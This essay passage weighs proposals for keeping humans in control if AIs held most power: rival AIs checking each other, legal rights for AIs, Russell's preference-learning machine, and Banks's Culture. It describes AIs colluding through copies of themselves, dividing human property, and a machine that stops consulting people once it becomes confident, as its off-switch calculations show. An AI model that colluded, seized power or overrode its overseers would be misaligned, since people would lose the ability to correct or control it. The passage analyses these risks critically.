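Another commenter on Hanson's post argues that people's real fear is a single centre of power. The commenter hopes that competition among many AIs would prevent one, just as people stopped kings and nobles from cheating by setting powerful groups against one another. James Madison defended the US Constitution in 1788 on similar grounds, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

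Rival AIs could do some of the checking that humans could not. A judge might be unable to follow an AI business's accounts, but she could listen to two other AIs argue about them. If an AI cheated its customers, a competitor could expose it and win their business. People could therefore take a complaint about one AI to another that did not work for it.

But a balance of power among strong parties does not always protect weaker ones. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain more than the others. AIs might divide up human property in the same way. They might also collude. Salib and Goldstein warn that private rights could stop protecting humans if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves.

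Rivals sometimes compete for the support of weaker people instead. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives gave many working men the vote, partly to outdo the Liberals. But those men could withdraw their labour, and there were enough of them to frighten a government. Humans who had nothing AIs wanted would be in Poland's position. The commenter adds that the law must stop anyone from centralising power. To enforce such a law, the other AIs would have to act together against any AI that was pulling ahead while they could still beat it.

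### An AI that carries out human wishes

Stuart Russell would rather build machines that have no ambitions of their own to keep in check. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and learn about them from what people do.

Russell and his colleagues have shown why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of costing them 10. It can go ahead, or it can ask people who know which is true and will stop a bad plan:

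go ahead = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

ask first = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine asks because it might be wrong and people would know. As it becomes surer of itself, the advantage shrinks. Suppose it is 99% sure that the plan is good, and people judge plans correctly only 95% of the time:

go ahead = 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8

ask first = 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 10 = 9.4

In this case, the machine does better by not asking. That is sensible if a two-year-old in the back of a self-driving car is reaching for the off switch, but a superintelligence might come to see most adults the same way. Sparrow objected that a superintelligence would consult people only as long as it wanted to, and these calculations imply that it would stop once it did better by not asking.

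Russell can reply that people's wishes are complicated and keep changing, so a well-made machine should never be that sure about anything important. That uncertainty would help, but something like a phobia of overruling people would protect them better, because it would work even when the machine was certain. The machine's builders would have to include it from the start, because nobody could add it later against the machine's will.

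People also want incompatible things. If half a town wants an airport and the other half wants quiet, a machine that decides whose wishes matter more is already governing the town. The obvious alternative is to let people vote and have the machine carry out the result.

### What would be left if AIs held most of the power

The table below assumes that AIs hold most of the power and that each proposal works as its supporters hope. The answers are inferences because the proposals don't include this test.

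| Proposal | Can humans object? | Can they refuse? | Can they leave? | Can they replace those in charge? | Can they block new rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared law (Hanson) | Yes, in the robots' courts | Yes, over their own property | If they can afford it | No | No |
| Rights for AIs (Salib and Goldstein, Barnett) | Yes, by suing | Yes, if they can live without the deal | If they can live without trade | Only while AIs accept human government | Only while AIs gain more from trade than from conflict |
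| Many rival AIs | Yes, through a rival AI | With a rival's backing | Yes, to another AI's territory | Sometimes, by changing sides | Only if enough rivals agree |
| An AI that serves human wishes (Russell) | Yes | Until it is sure they are wrong | Until it is sure they are wrong | Until it is sure they are wrong | Until it is sure they are wrong |

Many of these answers would change if AIs lost interest in trade or became too sure of their own judgement. Rival AIs come closest to giving humans what the tenant has, which is help from someone powerful enough to overrule the landlord. Rival AIs would be much more useful if humans set up the courts and the limits on copying while humans could still enforce them.

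### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society in which humans have almost everything these proposals promise. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a civilisation of about thirty trillion people who don't use money and don't need to work. Humans live in good health for 350 to 400 years and can switch off pain. AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the artificial worlds where most people live.

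Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and everyone it affects, human or machine, has one vote. Manners take the place of laws. If someone commits murder, a machine follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never do it again. After a vote, the AI that runs the habitat usually carries out the decision and monitors the result. Humans take turns as something like liaison officers.

Banks writes that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and he says the same of drones, which are AIs about as intelligent as humans. The equal-intelligence objection is partly right about the Culture, because humans and drones are not each other's pets or slaves. But the Mind flies the ship without needing either of them.

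Humans in the Culture do well on the first three questions. They can object to anything, and nothing is compulsory. They can also leave, although those who renounce the Culture lose its technology, and its agents watch where they go. The last two questions are harder. If the people of a habitat voted to replace its Mind with a simpler machine they could control, some Mind would probably have to carry out the decision. Banks does not say that it would refuse, but he writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

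Critics have noticed that the Minds are in charge of the Culture. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says that the Minds govern the worlds where the Culture's people live. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, quotes David Pattie's remark that in the novel *Excession* the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads.

Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), which compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of the first book, but Aslan raises the army and defeats the witch, and the children are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky thinks the Minds also take over the role of main character. He would object even if they never meddled in anyone's life, because humans need to be needed and the Minds don't need them.

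Banks saw part of this problem. He writes that people in the Culture would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty, so they take vicarious pride in the Culture's efforts to help less fortunate civilisations. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do this work better and faster without those people. He also asks what people would live for once there was nobody left to rescue.

Yudkowsky would let people gradually grow into Minds themselves rather than ban minds greater than human ones. He would start with a superintelligence that had no feelings and so would not be a character in the story. One commenter doubts that this would work, because somebody would want to grow as fast as possible and would soon overshadow everyone else. The plan also deals with importance better than with control, because a superintelligence without feelings might leave humans as the only characters and still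 decide what they could do.

Defenders of the Culture can say that its citizens have lost nothing they should want. Hardly anyone influences world history now, and a nurse in Leeds does not feel wronged because the prime minister has more influence than she does. In the Culture she would still have friends, children and several centuries to learn the cello. Banks told Roberts (2014) in an interview that people there make art because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know that almost any Mind could do it better. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that humans do need the Minds, to protect them from other humans who want to seize power.

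This answers the complaint about importance well, though the nurse might reasonably miss having patients. It is less convincing about control. Banks also told Roberts that technology in the Culture is "absolutely at the command of the humans", but he was talking about machines that cannot think, and nobody commands the Minds. Someone could object to this without wanting power over others, simply because they don't want a master.

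The best evidence that votes count in the Culture comes from before its great war with the Idirans, when its ships and habitats voted on whether to fight. The minority who were against it declared themselves neutral and left. The rest let them go, and many never came back. But the Minds had votes as well, and the people who left took millions of ships with them. Banks does not describe a vote in which all the humans opposed all the Minds.
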